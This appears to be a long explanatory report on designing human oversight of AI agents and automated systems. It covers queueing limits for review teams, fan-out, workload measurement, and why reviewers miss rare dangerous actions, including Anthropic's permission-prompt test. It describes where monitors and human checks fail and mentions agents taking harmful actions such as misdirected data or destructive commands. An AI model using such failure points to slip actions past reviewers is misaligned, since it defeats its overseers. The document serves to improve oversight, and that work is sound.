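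An average is a weak test here, for the same reason that it was a weak test of a supervisor's response time. Under the Erlang C assumptions, the share of referrals that wait longer than a time t is P × e^(−(cμ − λ)t). If the agency had to start each check within ten minutes, at 24 referrals an hour, the results would be:

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Average wait | Share waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
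| 3 | 0.8 | 6.5 min | 24% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.1 min | 2% |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.3 min | 0.1% |

A team of three reviewers passes Besanson's test, but nearly a quarter of referrals still miss the deadline. Getting that share below 1% takes five reviewers, who would be idle more than half the time. That can look like waste to anyone who judges the team by how busy it is. If the deadline applied to the decision rather than the start of the check, the review would take up six of the ten minutes.

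Refusing by default can also do harm. A delayed purchase order is usually just a nuisance, but if the agency refuses the software's suspension of a payment, the payment is restored and the money may go to a fraudster. If the agency leaves the suspension in place, claimants go without money because the agency is understaffed. The agency has to choose between these before the queue gets long.

Changing the referral rule can shorten waits more than hiring another reviewer. At 28.5 referrals an hour, halving the number of referrals would cut the average wait from 36 minutes to less than one minute, while adding a fourth reviewer would cut it to 2.3 minutes. Besanson makes a similar point about agents that plan around the rules and so trigger fewer referrals. Reducing referrals is an improvement only if the cases no longer referred didn't need a person.

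*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models this trade-off mathematically. Its algorithm decides which social media posts to send to human moderators by weighing the harm from posts nobody reviews against the delay that each extra review adds to the queue. It also accounts for slower learning when the queue is congested, because it learns from the moderators' decisions.

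The Erlang C formula assumes that a reviewer is as reliable on the hundredth case of the day as on the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model of a human reviewing an AI coding agent's actions, each referral tires the reviewer a little, and safety is greatest when the system refers fewer than all actions. Because this result comes from a model, not a study of people, it doesn't establish the best referral rate for any real team. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and, when referrals exceed it, slow the system, pause some agents or add reviewers.

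Besanson's simulation had two reviewers who took six minutes per case. Their utilisation was about 0.42, so the average wait would have been little more than a minute. The simulation therefore does not show how the SARC design performs under a heavy workload.

### How well the formulas fit real work

Most of the evidence on whether these formulas work comes from call centres and hospitals. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

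*Call center data analysis and model validation* (Koole, Li and Ding, 2024) compared simulations with 237 days of records from a Dutch call centre. Some textbook assumptions held up well. Within any 15-minute period, calls arrived about as randomly as the theory assumes. Handling times were closer to lognormal than exponential, but assuming exponential times made almost no difference to the predictions as long as the day's average was right.

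Leaving out staff breaks caused far larger errors. When Koole and colleagues predicted the share of calls answered within 60 seconds, the typical error was about 3 percentage points with breaks included and 8.5 without them. Paid breaks took up only 6.7% of working time. If the agency's reviewers lost the same share of their time, its capacity would drop to 28 referrals an hour and the average wait would rise from 6.5 minutes to about 11.

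Robbins and colleagues tested Erlang C against a more realistic simulation in 1,000 different settings. The formula was usually too pessimistic. On average it predicted a wait of 37 seconds, compared with 3 seconds in the simulation, mainly because it ignores callers who hang up and shorten the queue for everyone else. Suspended payments don't leave the queue this way, so the agency shouldn't count on the formula to overestimate their wait.

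The formula was too optimistic mostly when the arrival rate was uncertain, especially in busy centres. Robbins and colleagues cite a comparison of forecast and actual call volumes for 11 call-centre projects. The average error was over 10% for eight of the projects and over 25% for four. If the agency expects 24 referrals an hour and gets 10% more, the average wait doubles to 13 minutes, and with 25% more the team is saturated.

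Automated systems can also produce referrals in bursts. An approximation by the mathematician John Kingman allows for this by replacing the 1 in the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula's (1 + C²)/2 with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. In an extreme case, if the agency's software ran overnight and delivered all 192 of the day's referrals at nine in the morning, the reviewers would still be busy for 80% of the day, but the average referral would wait over three hours, a delay that a staffing plan based on daily totals would not account for.

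People also change speed as the queue grows, which the standard formulas leave out. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied a large US teaching hospital. When load rose by 10%, heart and chest surgery patients stayed about two days (roughly 20%) less. Porters who moved patients also sped up, but only by about 3% for a 20% rise in load. The extra speed did not last, and a week with load 1% above average added almost six hours to surgical patients' stays.

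*Past the Point of Speeding Up*, another hospital study, found that once occupancy passed a certain level, staff could no longer compensate by working harder, and patients' stays grew longer again. A review team's queue would likewise be shorter than the formula predicts during a brief rush and longer after a sustained one.

Quality can also fall while the queue still looks manageable, which is a more serious problem. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Researchers identify the safety tipping point at which hospitals fail* (2014) describes a study of 82,280 high-risk patients in 83 German hospitals. Deaths rose sharply once occupancy passed 92.5%, a level at which every hospital still had empty beds. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, who ran the study, argue in *Stress on the Ward* that by then managers have run out of ways to relieve the pressure, so front-line staff have to ration their effort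 and make more mistakes under stress. A University of Basel study, which Niggli describes in *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality*, found that smaller hospitals reach their limit at much lower occupancy, which is consistent with small teams needing more slack.

These studies were observational, so sicker patients or other differences between busy and quiet periods may explain part of the effect. Bed occupancy also differs from how busy staff are, and 92.5% should not become a target for reviewers. An organisation described in a TinyFish newsletter may show the same pattern in software. Its average time to complete a code change rose and then recovered, while the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

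Hurried checks can distort the staffing calculation. Suppose the agency's reviewers respond to a long queue by cutting each check from six minutes to four. Measured capacity rises to 45 referrals an hour, and by the formula, two reviewers could now handle 24 an hour with an average wait of about seven minutes. A manager could then cut one of the three reviewers, even though the checks were shortened only because the team was too small. The review time in the formula has to come from cases that reviewers checked properly, while nobody was waiting for them to finish.

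## Finding how much one person can supervise at once

The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how long each machine can run without help and how long the help takes. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out and calculate it from those two times.

### Fan-out with and without waiting

Suppose the public agency also uses AI agents to collect missing documents from claimants. Each agent can work alone for 20 minutes before it gets stuck, and the supervisor needs four minutes to get it going again. The basic formula is:

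fan-out = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time per intervention) + 1

Here one supervisor can handle 20 ÷ 4 + 1, or six agents. After the supervisor helps one agent, it runs for 20 minutes before getting stuck again, which is enough time to help the other five for four minutes each.

With six agents the supervisor is busy every minute, and the arrangement works only if the agents get stuck in strict rotation. If two get stuck together, one has to wait. An agent may also wait because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both kinds of delay to the formula:

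fan-out = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ (time per intervention + waiting time)) + 1

If each agent waits an average of six minutes while the supervisor finishes other work or catches up on what that agent is doing, fan-out is 20 ÷ (4 + 6) + 1, or three. Cummings and Mitchell offer this as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many machines a person will manage.

Waiting time rises with the number of agents, for the same reasons that a review queue lengthens as a team gets busier. An agency that measured waiting time with two agents and then assigned five would overestimate how much its supervisor could handle.

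The supervisor of three agents may not look busy. Each agent needs four minutes of hands-on attention in every 30-minute cycle of working, waiting and getting help, so the three together take up 12 minutes in every 30. A manager who saw the supervisor idle for 60% of the day might well add more agents, but during some of that idle time an agent is stuck and nobody has noticed.

Fan-out also leaves out what a machine does while it waits. A six-minute wait is tolerable if a stuck agent stops, but if it carries on and sends claimants' documents to the wrong people, the supervisor may have only seconds to prevent harm.

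### Experiments with several drones or missiles

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, most of them serving officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew planned routes on their own. The person had to change the plan when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, arm and fire the weapons. After at least 90 minutes of training, everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

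Including the delays made the estimated capacity 36% to 67% lower than the basic formula gave, depending on how much the software helped. The smallest reduction, 36%, was in the most automated version, where the drones armed and fired unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Problems that people had not noticed accounted for 63% of the delay in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, far more than drones queueing for attention.

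One version of the software tried to reduce workload by highlighting upcoming busy periods and recommending schedule changes to avoid them. Instead, people fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. According to the revised formula, they could not effectively control even the four drones they had.

Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Cummings and Mitchell also recorded lost awareness whenever a drone needed help and the person was doing nothing, so someone who had seen the problem and was thinking about it would have counted as unaware.

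In an earlier and larger experiment, Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel control 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight, redirecting them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, their awareness of the situation and their scores on three measures of performance were significantly worse. Nelson found a limit at a much lower number in a simulator where people monitored three or five drones. Monitoring five significantly worsened performance and raised workload.

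The limits of five drones and 16 missiles are consistent because a highly autonomous missile that occasionally needs a new target takes less attention than a drone whose pictures someone has to examine. Cummings and Mitchell list other simulator studies in which one person controlled from one to 12 aircraft, depending on how much the aircraft could do alone. An organisation can't use a number from any of these experiments without checking that its own machines need help as rarely and as briefly as those in the experiment.

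### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest trial of this kind took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for urban training. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes from it that one person can. On the main days, one commander wearing a virtual-reality headset supervised 81 to 93 real drones and ground robots, plus at least 30 simulated ones. The robots searched buildings and dealt with mock explosives and hostile fighters. Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, and only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates counted as overload.

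Teams wrote mission plans beforehand, and a single instruction could send a group of robots to survey a building, with software choosing which ones went, so the commander did not have to supervise a hundred separate jobs. In Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm 100 robots study finds*, Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play and making small adjustments. The number of group tasks in progress is therefore a better guide to the commander's workload than the number of robots. If the agency had 100 agents each chasing a different claimant's documents, one instruction would rarely solve more than one problem, so its supervisor would get little of this benefit.

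Equipment failure overloaded the commander. The longest spell of overload lasted just over four minutes, while the communications network kept failing and the commander was struggling to start 30 simulated robots. Half an hour later, the commander had more than 100 simulated robots at work, and workload stayed mostly in the normal range. The basic fan-out formula assumes that machines need help independently, at different times, but a network fault affects all of them at once. Cummings has a similar worry about the remote staff who support self-driving cars, and warns in Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) that communication delays or a stressed operator could lead to deaths.

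Only two people served as commander, and both had helped develop the system over four years. Other staff swapped batteries, watched for safety problems in the field and handled the software that passed on the commander's instructions. The trial showed that an expert with a support team can direct a swarm this large, but it is much weaker evidence that a newly trained employee working alone could.

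### Where the 70% rule comes from

By a common rule of thumb, a supervisor's performance drops once they are busy more than about 70% of the time. In the agency's example, four agents would keep the supervisor busy for 16 minutes in every 24, or 67% of the time, and five would raise that to 83%. The rule therefore allows four agents, whereas the basic formula allows six, or three after adding a six-minute wait.

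Cummings and Mitchell present the rule as established and cite three works, including a 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload by David Schmidt and a 1983 book by William Rouse on engineering models of people and machines. The most direct experimental support comes from the missile study, in which Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70% was a valid threshold for predicting a significant fall in performance and suggested that it might apply more widely.

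This evidence is weak support for a general rule. An experiment with 8, 12 and 16 missiles can show that people cope less well at the top of the range, but it can't show precisely where the decline begins or whether it would begin at the same point in other work. Cummings and Mitchell themselves call utilisation a gross measure, because it treats all busy time as alike.

The 85% rule is still a reasonable warning level for supervisors whose machines can need help urgently and without notice, because somebody who is busy 85% of the time will usually be in the middle of something else when a machine needs help. The rule is less relevant to the agency's three payment reviewers. Their utilisation is 80%, but their cases can wait a few minutes, so the length of the queue and the quality of the checks are better signs of whether they are overloaded.

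### How to measure workload

Busyness is often a misleading measure of workload. Researchers also use questionnaires, extra tasks and bodily signs, but each of these misses something.

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own effort, frustration and performance. It costs almost nothing, but people usually fill it in after the task is over, so their rating of a two-hour shift can fail to reflect a four-minute crisis. Different people also use the scale differently. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can estimate the ratings that people would give a task. Good estimates could help designers compare two screens before building them, but a manager could not use them to find out how one supervisor was coping on a given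 afternoon.

Adams and colleagues tried to catch short peaks in workload by asking the commander for ratings about every ten minutes, on a simpler scale from 1 to 7. On the day official visitors watched, the commander did a great deal of work and reported high stress, but rated the workload as quite low. During the shift with the network failures, only one scheduled rating coincided with a peak in estimated workload, and it was missed because of the distraction. Ratings are therefore most likely to be missing during the peaks, when they would be most informative.

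A secondary task can measure how much attention a person has to spare. The experimenter gives people a minor extra job and sees how well they do it, assuming they will neglect it when the main job takes all their attention. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, people had to answer occasional questions from a simulated commanding officer. Slow or missing answers suggest that a person has no attention to spare. But the extra task also uses some of the attention it is meant to measure, and a conscientious person may answer promptly and neglect the main job instead.

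Heart rate, breathing and speech can be recorded continuously without interrupting anyone, but they also respond to things other than workload. On the visitors' day, the sensors showed *physical* overload for a commander who was moving too little to explain it, and Adams and colleagues attributed this to stress. Their noise meter also malfunctioned on every shift. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the software estimated visual workload from a model of a simpler task, although visual work was probably a large part of the job. The 3.2% overload figure is therefore a rough estimate.

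Records of time spent busy are easy to collect for any job done on a computer, and they don't depend on anyone's opinion of how hard the work felt. But they measure activity, whether or not it achieves anything. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents whose work contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, which a log would have recorded as busy time, but they often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though the share of defects they found varied substantially.

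The measures fail in different ways, so a disagreement between them is useful. A supervisor who rates their workload as low but takes longer and longer to answer routine questions may be more stretched than they realise. One who reports exhaustion despite long quiet periods in the log may be struggling to stay alert.

### Why too little work is also a problem

Performance falls when workload is very low as well as when it is very high. A supervisor with nothing to do gets bored, comes to assume that all is well and stops following what the machines are doing. Cummings and Mitchell note that the supervisor can then take anywhere from seconds to minutes to recognise a problem. Like Bainbridge's control-room operators, the supervisor then has to respond without an up-to-date understanding of the system.

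This complicates the use of fan-out, the number of machines one person could in theory run. Fan-out rises as automation improves, because each machine can be left alone for longer. If the agency keeps the same number of machines, the supervisor has less and less to do. If it adds machines until the supervisor is busy again, each one gets only a brief glance, and a shared fault will leave more of them stuck at once.

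One answer is to have the software take over tasks when the person is busy and hand them back when things are quiet. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, studied this in three experiments, each with 40 participants handling several tasks in a simulation. Workload remained higher for a while after a task switched between manual and automatic control. Frequent switching could therefore add to the load it is supposed to relieve, and the relief will come late if the software waits until the person is overloaded. A steadier option is to give supervisors related work that they can drop at once, such as reading through cases the agents finished the day before. This keeps them familiar with the agents' work and leaves them free to respond when something goes wrong.

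### Anaesthesiologists covering several operating rooms

Most evidence on supervising several things at once comes from simulators. Surgery is a rare source of evidence from work with real consequences, because in the United States one anaesthesiologist often directs the anaesthesia in several operating rooms at the same time.

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, used hospital records of major operations between 2010 and 2017, excluding heart surgery. They matched similar patients whose anaesthesiologists were covering different numbers of overlapping operations, then counted the patients who died within 30 days or had one of six kinds of serious complication, such as heart, breathing or bleeding problems.

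According to Plastic Surgery Practice, 5.06% of patients had one of these outcomes when the anaesthesiologist covered one to two operations, and 5.75% when the anaesthesiologist covered three to four. This is a relative increase of 14%, or about seven more patients per thousand. The rate was also higher with two to three operations than with one to two.

No one working in the hospital would notice an increase this small. A study would need roughly 17,000 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Staff who say that covering four rooms has never caused them trouble may be reporting their experience accurately, even if the arrangement is harming patients.

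The study can't prove that the heavier coverage caused the harm, because hospitals don't assign anaesthesiologists at random and matching accounts only for differences that appear in the records. The true effect could be larger than the one Burns and colleagues found if managers gave the simplest operations to the busiest anaesthesiologists, or smaller if hospitals had each anaesthesiologist cover more operations on days when other things were also going badly.

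Some of this should carry over to supervising machines. Two agents can get stuck at the same time, just as two rooms can need the anaesthesiologist at once, and in both cases the supervisor has to work out what has been happening before they can help. The result is also a good reason to compare outcomes at different workloads instead of relying on supervisors' own sense of whether they are coping.

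The thresholds do not carry over directly to AI agents. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* explains that the people under supervision are nurse anaesthetists, anaesthesia assistants and doctors in training. Each can watch one patient throughout, recognise that something is wrong, call for help and start treatment before it arrives. An AI agent may not recognise its own mistake, in which case nobody calls the supervisor. Several copies of the same agent can also make the same mistake on the same day, which is much less likely with four nurses. However, an organisation can often pause an agent for an hour without much harm, whereas nobody can pause a patient's care in the middle of an operation.

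### People running several AI agents

Software developers are among the first people to supervise several AI agents as part of their ordinary work. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft for *ParallelPilot*. On average, these users spent 45% of their coding time running agents in parallel, and eight typically ran three at once. Most had started doing this to fill the time spent waiting for a single agent to finish. One said that with five or six running, they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

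The team then built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and which need attention. Sixteen developers, most fairly new to running agents in parallel, worked on two small projects for up to 20 minutes each, one with the dashboard and one with their usual kind of tools.

| Average result | Usual tools | With dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
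| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Felt that interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. In terms of fan-out, the dashboard seems to have reduced the time that agents spent waiting unnoticed, which was the largest source of delay in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. It did little to help with the intervention itself, where the developer has to understand what the agent has done and correct it. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in control.

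Nobody in the experiment had to review the code or merge it into a larger product, so the extra agent is a gain in how many agents a person can keep running, not necessarily in how many they can oversee. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a developer who read every line could not keep up with even one agent that wrote continuously. Running three would mean leaving most of the code unread or making the agents wait.

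Monitoring several AI tools may also be tiring. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues in *Harvard Business Review*, reports a 2026 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. They link "AI brain fry", or mental fatigue from excessive use or constant monitoring of AI tools, to more errors, a feeling of having too many decisions to make, and plans to quit.

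A survey like this is good evidence that many people find the work draining, but poor evidence about errors, because workers know only about the mistakes they have noticed, and tired or unhappy people may remember more of them. It also can't establish cause, because people in badly run, overloaded jobs might use more AI to cope, and would be exhausted and keen to leave anyway. BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in how they understand the problem. The finding may still be right, but a company that wanted to act on it should first check its own records to compare the error rates of people who oversee many tools with those of people who oversee few.

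Fan-out calculations treat the time a machine can be left alone as fixed, but the designers of an AI agent can decide when it asks for help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents sharing one person, who is available only some of the time and can answer one question at a time. An agent that lacks information can search for it, which avoids interrupting the person if the search succeeds, or ask immediately and work on other parts of the task while it waits. This situation already occurs at Anthropic, where an internal study cited in the paper describes employees building tools to sort competing requests from their agents.

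In the model, an agent with more work it can do without the missing information can ask for that information sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for an answer. The person supervising it then gets more questions. An organisation that gives its agents longer tasks in the hope of needing fewer supervisors should therefore count how many questions arrive per hour before it assigns anyone another agent.

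## Checking that reviewers still notice rare errors

A reviewer with enough time and a manageable workload can still miss an error in plain view. This is most likely when errors are rare, so the problem tends to grow as the automated system improves.

### How a filter changes what reviewers see

Suppose the agency's document-collecting agents take 10,000 actions, and ten of them are dangerous, such as emailing one claimant's medical records to another. Nobody has time to check every action, so the agency adds a filter that refers suspicious ones to a reviewer. The filter catches nine of the dangerous actions and misses one, which nobody reviews. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 200. The reviewer therefore gets about 209 referrals, of which about 4% are dangerous.

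Most of the referrals are false alarms, even though the filter is right about 98% of harmless actions, because there are 999 harmless actions for every dangerous one. The general formula is:

share of referrals that are dangerous = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of all actions that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous actions that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless actions that it flags. If the agents improve until only one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the filter stays the same, the share of flagged actions that are dangerous falls from 4% to less than 0.5%.

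Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, has an automated check that screens risky commands before they run. A cautious first stage flags commands, and a second stage reconsiders the flagged ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the first stage alone and for the whole process. The table applies those rates to the agency's 10,000 actions and assumes that a person reviews everything the filter flags, at ten an hour. In Claude Code, the check usually blocks a flagged action and lets the agent try something else.

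| Filter | Dangerous actions caught, of 10 | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous share of referrals | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 9 | 200 | 4% | 21 hours |
| Claude Code, first stage only | 9.3 | 849 | 1% | 86 hours |
| Claude Code, both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% | 5 hours |

The first stage alone lets fewer dangerous actions through than the two stages together, but the reviewer then has to find one dangerous action among about 92 referrals. If the reviewer would spot 70% of the dangerous actions in that case, and 90% when dangerous actions made up 17% of referrals, then 6.5 of the ten would be stopped with the first stage alone and 7.5 with both stages. Sending people more referrals could therefore make the agency less safe. The real rates are uncertain, since the two-stage miss rate of 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions.

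### Three reasons people miss rare errors

How much a reviewer's detection suffers depends on why they miss things. Psychologists have studied three mechanisms that are easy to confuse.

| Mechanism | What brings it on | What should improve detection |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching | A break, or a more engaging task |
| Rarity effect | Few errors among the cases | More frequent errors |
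| Habituation | Repeats of the same prompt | Fewer repeats, or a prompt that looks different |

All three can affect the same person on the same afternoon, so a rising miss rate doesn't tell a manager which remedy to try.

### Watching for a long time

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth imitated their work with a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump, which observers had to report. Detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

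Researchers still disagree about why attention declines over time. Overload theories hold that watching for a faint signal is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Underload theories hold that monotony lets the mind wander. Some newer accounts suggest that people still have the resources but gradually lose control over their attention, or that they keep weighing the task against something more rewarding they could be doing.

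Evidence supports both overload and underload as explanations for declining performance. One study found no decline at an intermediate level of demand, but other studies have not always reproduced this result. Observers may also become less willing to report a signal, even if they can see it as well as before.

Some critics argue that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of laboratory experiments, which impose a dull task with no consequences. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars and people doing surveillance work show similar declines. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of experts at work, found no decrement among 360 specialists who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they detected did not change over as many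 as 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. Their reading time also fell from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%.

These specialists set their own pace and chose when to rest, and a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it. The result is reassuring for the agency's payment reviewers, who work in much the same way, but less so for the supervisor who has 60 seconds to stop a faulty payment file. The supervisor's task is much closer to Mackworth's clock, because the signal comes and goes.

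The recall rate may have fallen because the specialists began to want more evidence before calling a woman back. In a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, radiologists also recalled fewer healthy women as they worked, but the number of cancers they detected fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases. People who become more reluctant to raise an alarm can miss more real problems, though they may not if they were raising too many alarms before.

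### Looking for something rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. In a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred. Traditional vigilance experiments used signals that soon disappeared, whereas in screening work the image remains until the person moves on, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

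Experts also miss more errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of all cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work.

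The two readings differed in more than rarity. The radiologists knew that the second was an experiment, and they did it away from the interruptions of the clinic. Evans and colleagues argue, plausibly, that motivation should have been higher when the patients seemed real, but some of the gap may still reflect working conditions.

Signal detection theory distinguishes how well people can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones (their sensitivity) and how much evidence they need before calling a case dangerous (their criterion). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence to report one, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so publication bias may have exaggerated the effect.

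For example, suppose a reviewer scores how dangerous each case seems. Scores average 0 for harmless cases and 2 for dangerous ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who stops every case scoring above 1 misses 16% of dangerous cases and wrongly stops 16% of harmless ones. If the reviewer raises the threshold to 1.5, wrongful stops fall to 7% but misses rise to 31%, even though the reviewer can tell the two kinds of case apart as well as before.

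Raising the criterion makes sense for a reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible. With nine dangerous actions among 209 referrals, accuracy is highest at a criterion of about 2.55, where the reviewer would be right about 96% of the time but miss 71% of the dangerous actions. An agency that rewarded its reviewers for overall accuracy would encourage them to set the criterion this high.

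In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Since most cases contained no target, the feedback mostly confirmed that they had been right to report nothing. Few overseers get such prompt feedback at work, so experiments that provide it may overstate the shift.

An overseer who finds many errors may still miss rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A payment reviewer who regularly corrects misspelled names may therefore overlook the one case where the software has matched a claimant to someone else's criminal record.

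The rarity effect may also overlap with the vigilance decrement. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people missed rare targets mainly while they were thinking about something else. Haste also contributes. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found far fewer misses when people could correct an answer they had given too quickly. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect has generally been hard to reduce, so an undo button is unlikely to be enough.

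### Seeing the same prompt again and again

Habituation can begin almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. Warnings whose appearance changed held people's attention better.

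This response is useful when a prompt means the same thing each time, but it becomes dangerous when the same box, with the same two buttons, appears for 50 harmless commands and then for a destructive one. A brain scan can't show whether a person would approve the destructive command, so researchers also need to test what people do.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a large test of this kind. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it.

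Testers rejected only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while Claude Code's automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers rejected six that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it allowed. People who review what a filter lets through may therefore be worst at spotting the errors it misses, which are the ones they are most needed for, perhaps because some of those commands also look harmless to people.

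Testers also rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed the same. This looks like habituation, but by the fiftieth prompt testers had also worked longer and had more reason to believe that dangerous commands were rare. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. If the timing was not random, people who click through prompts quickly may be overrepresented among those who saw 50.

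With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points either way. A bigger concern is that the figure may not apply to developers at work. The testers were not using their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, so they may have been less careful than someone working on a live product. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

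Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would keep missing them or whether catching one would have made them more alert. The planted command was also "clearly dangerous" and had no particular connection with the task. In real use, an agent's dangerous action often looks like a sensible next step, which could make it harder for people and software to spot.

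A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a tester who rejected every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier account put the check's false-alarm rate at 0.4% on its own employees' commands, but the August article gives none for the testers.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code. It published the experiment to support making the automated check the default, which lets the agent work longer without interruption. None of this makes the figures wrong, and modest design flaws couldn't explain a gap of 75 percentage points. But the test compared the check with people clicking through prompts during other work, not with careful reviewers. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

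### What a 97% approval rate can show

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Users who reject 3% reject many more than that, presumably because they wanted something done differently. The rate doesn't show whether the dangerous commands are among the ones they reject.

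Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for their approval, compared with 3% of single commands. They may pay more attention to plans, which appear less often and involve choices they care about. But the gap could also arise if users paid the same attention to both. If a plan has 16 steps and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each one, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, whereas a single command often carries out something the user has already agreed to.

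To find out whether people examine plans more closely, researchers would have to put equally serious errors into plans and single commands and compare how many errors people catch in each. Until then, the gap is a reason to try asking people to approve plans, but it does not prove that they would catch more serious errors that way.

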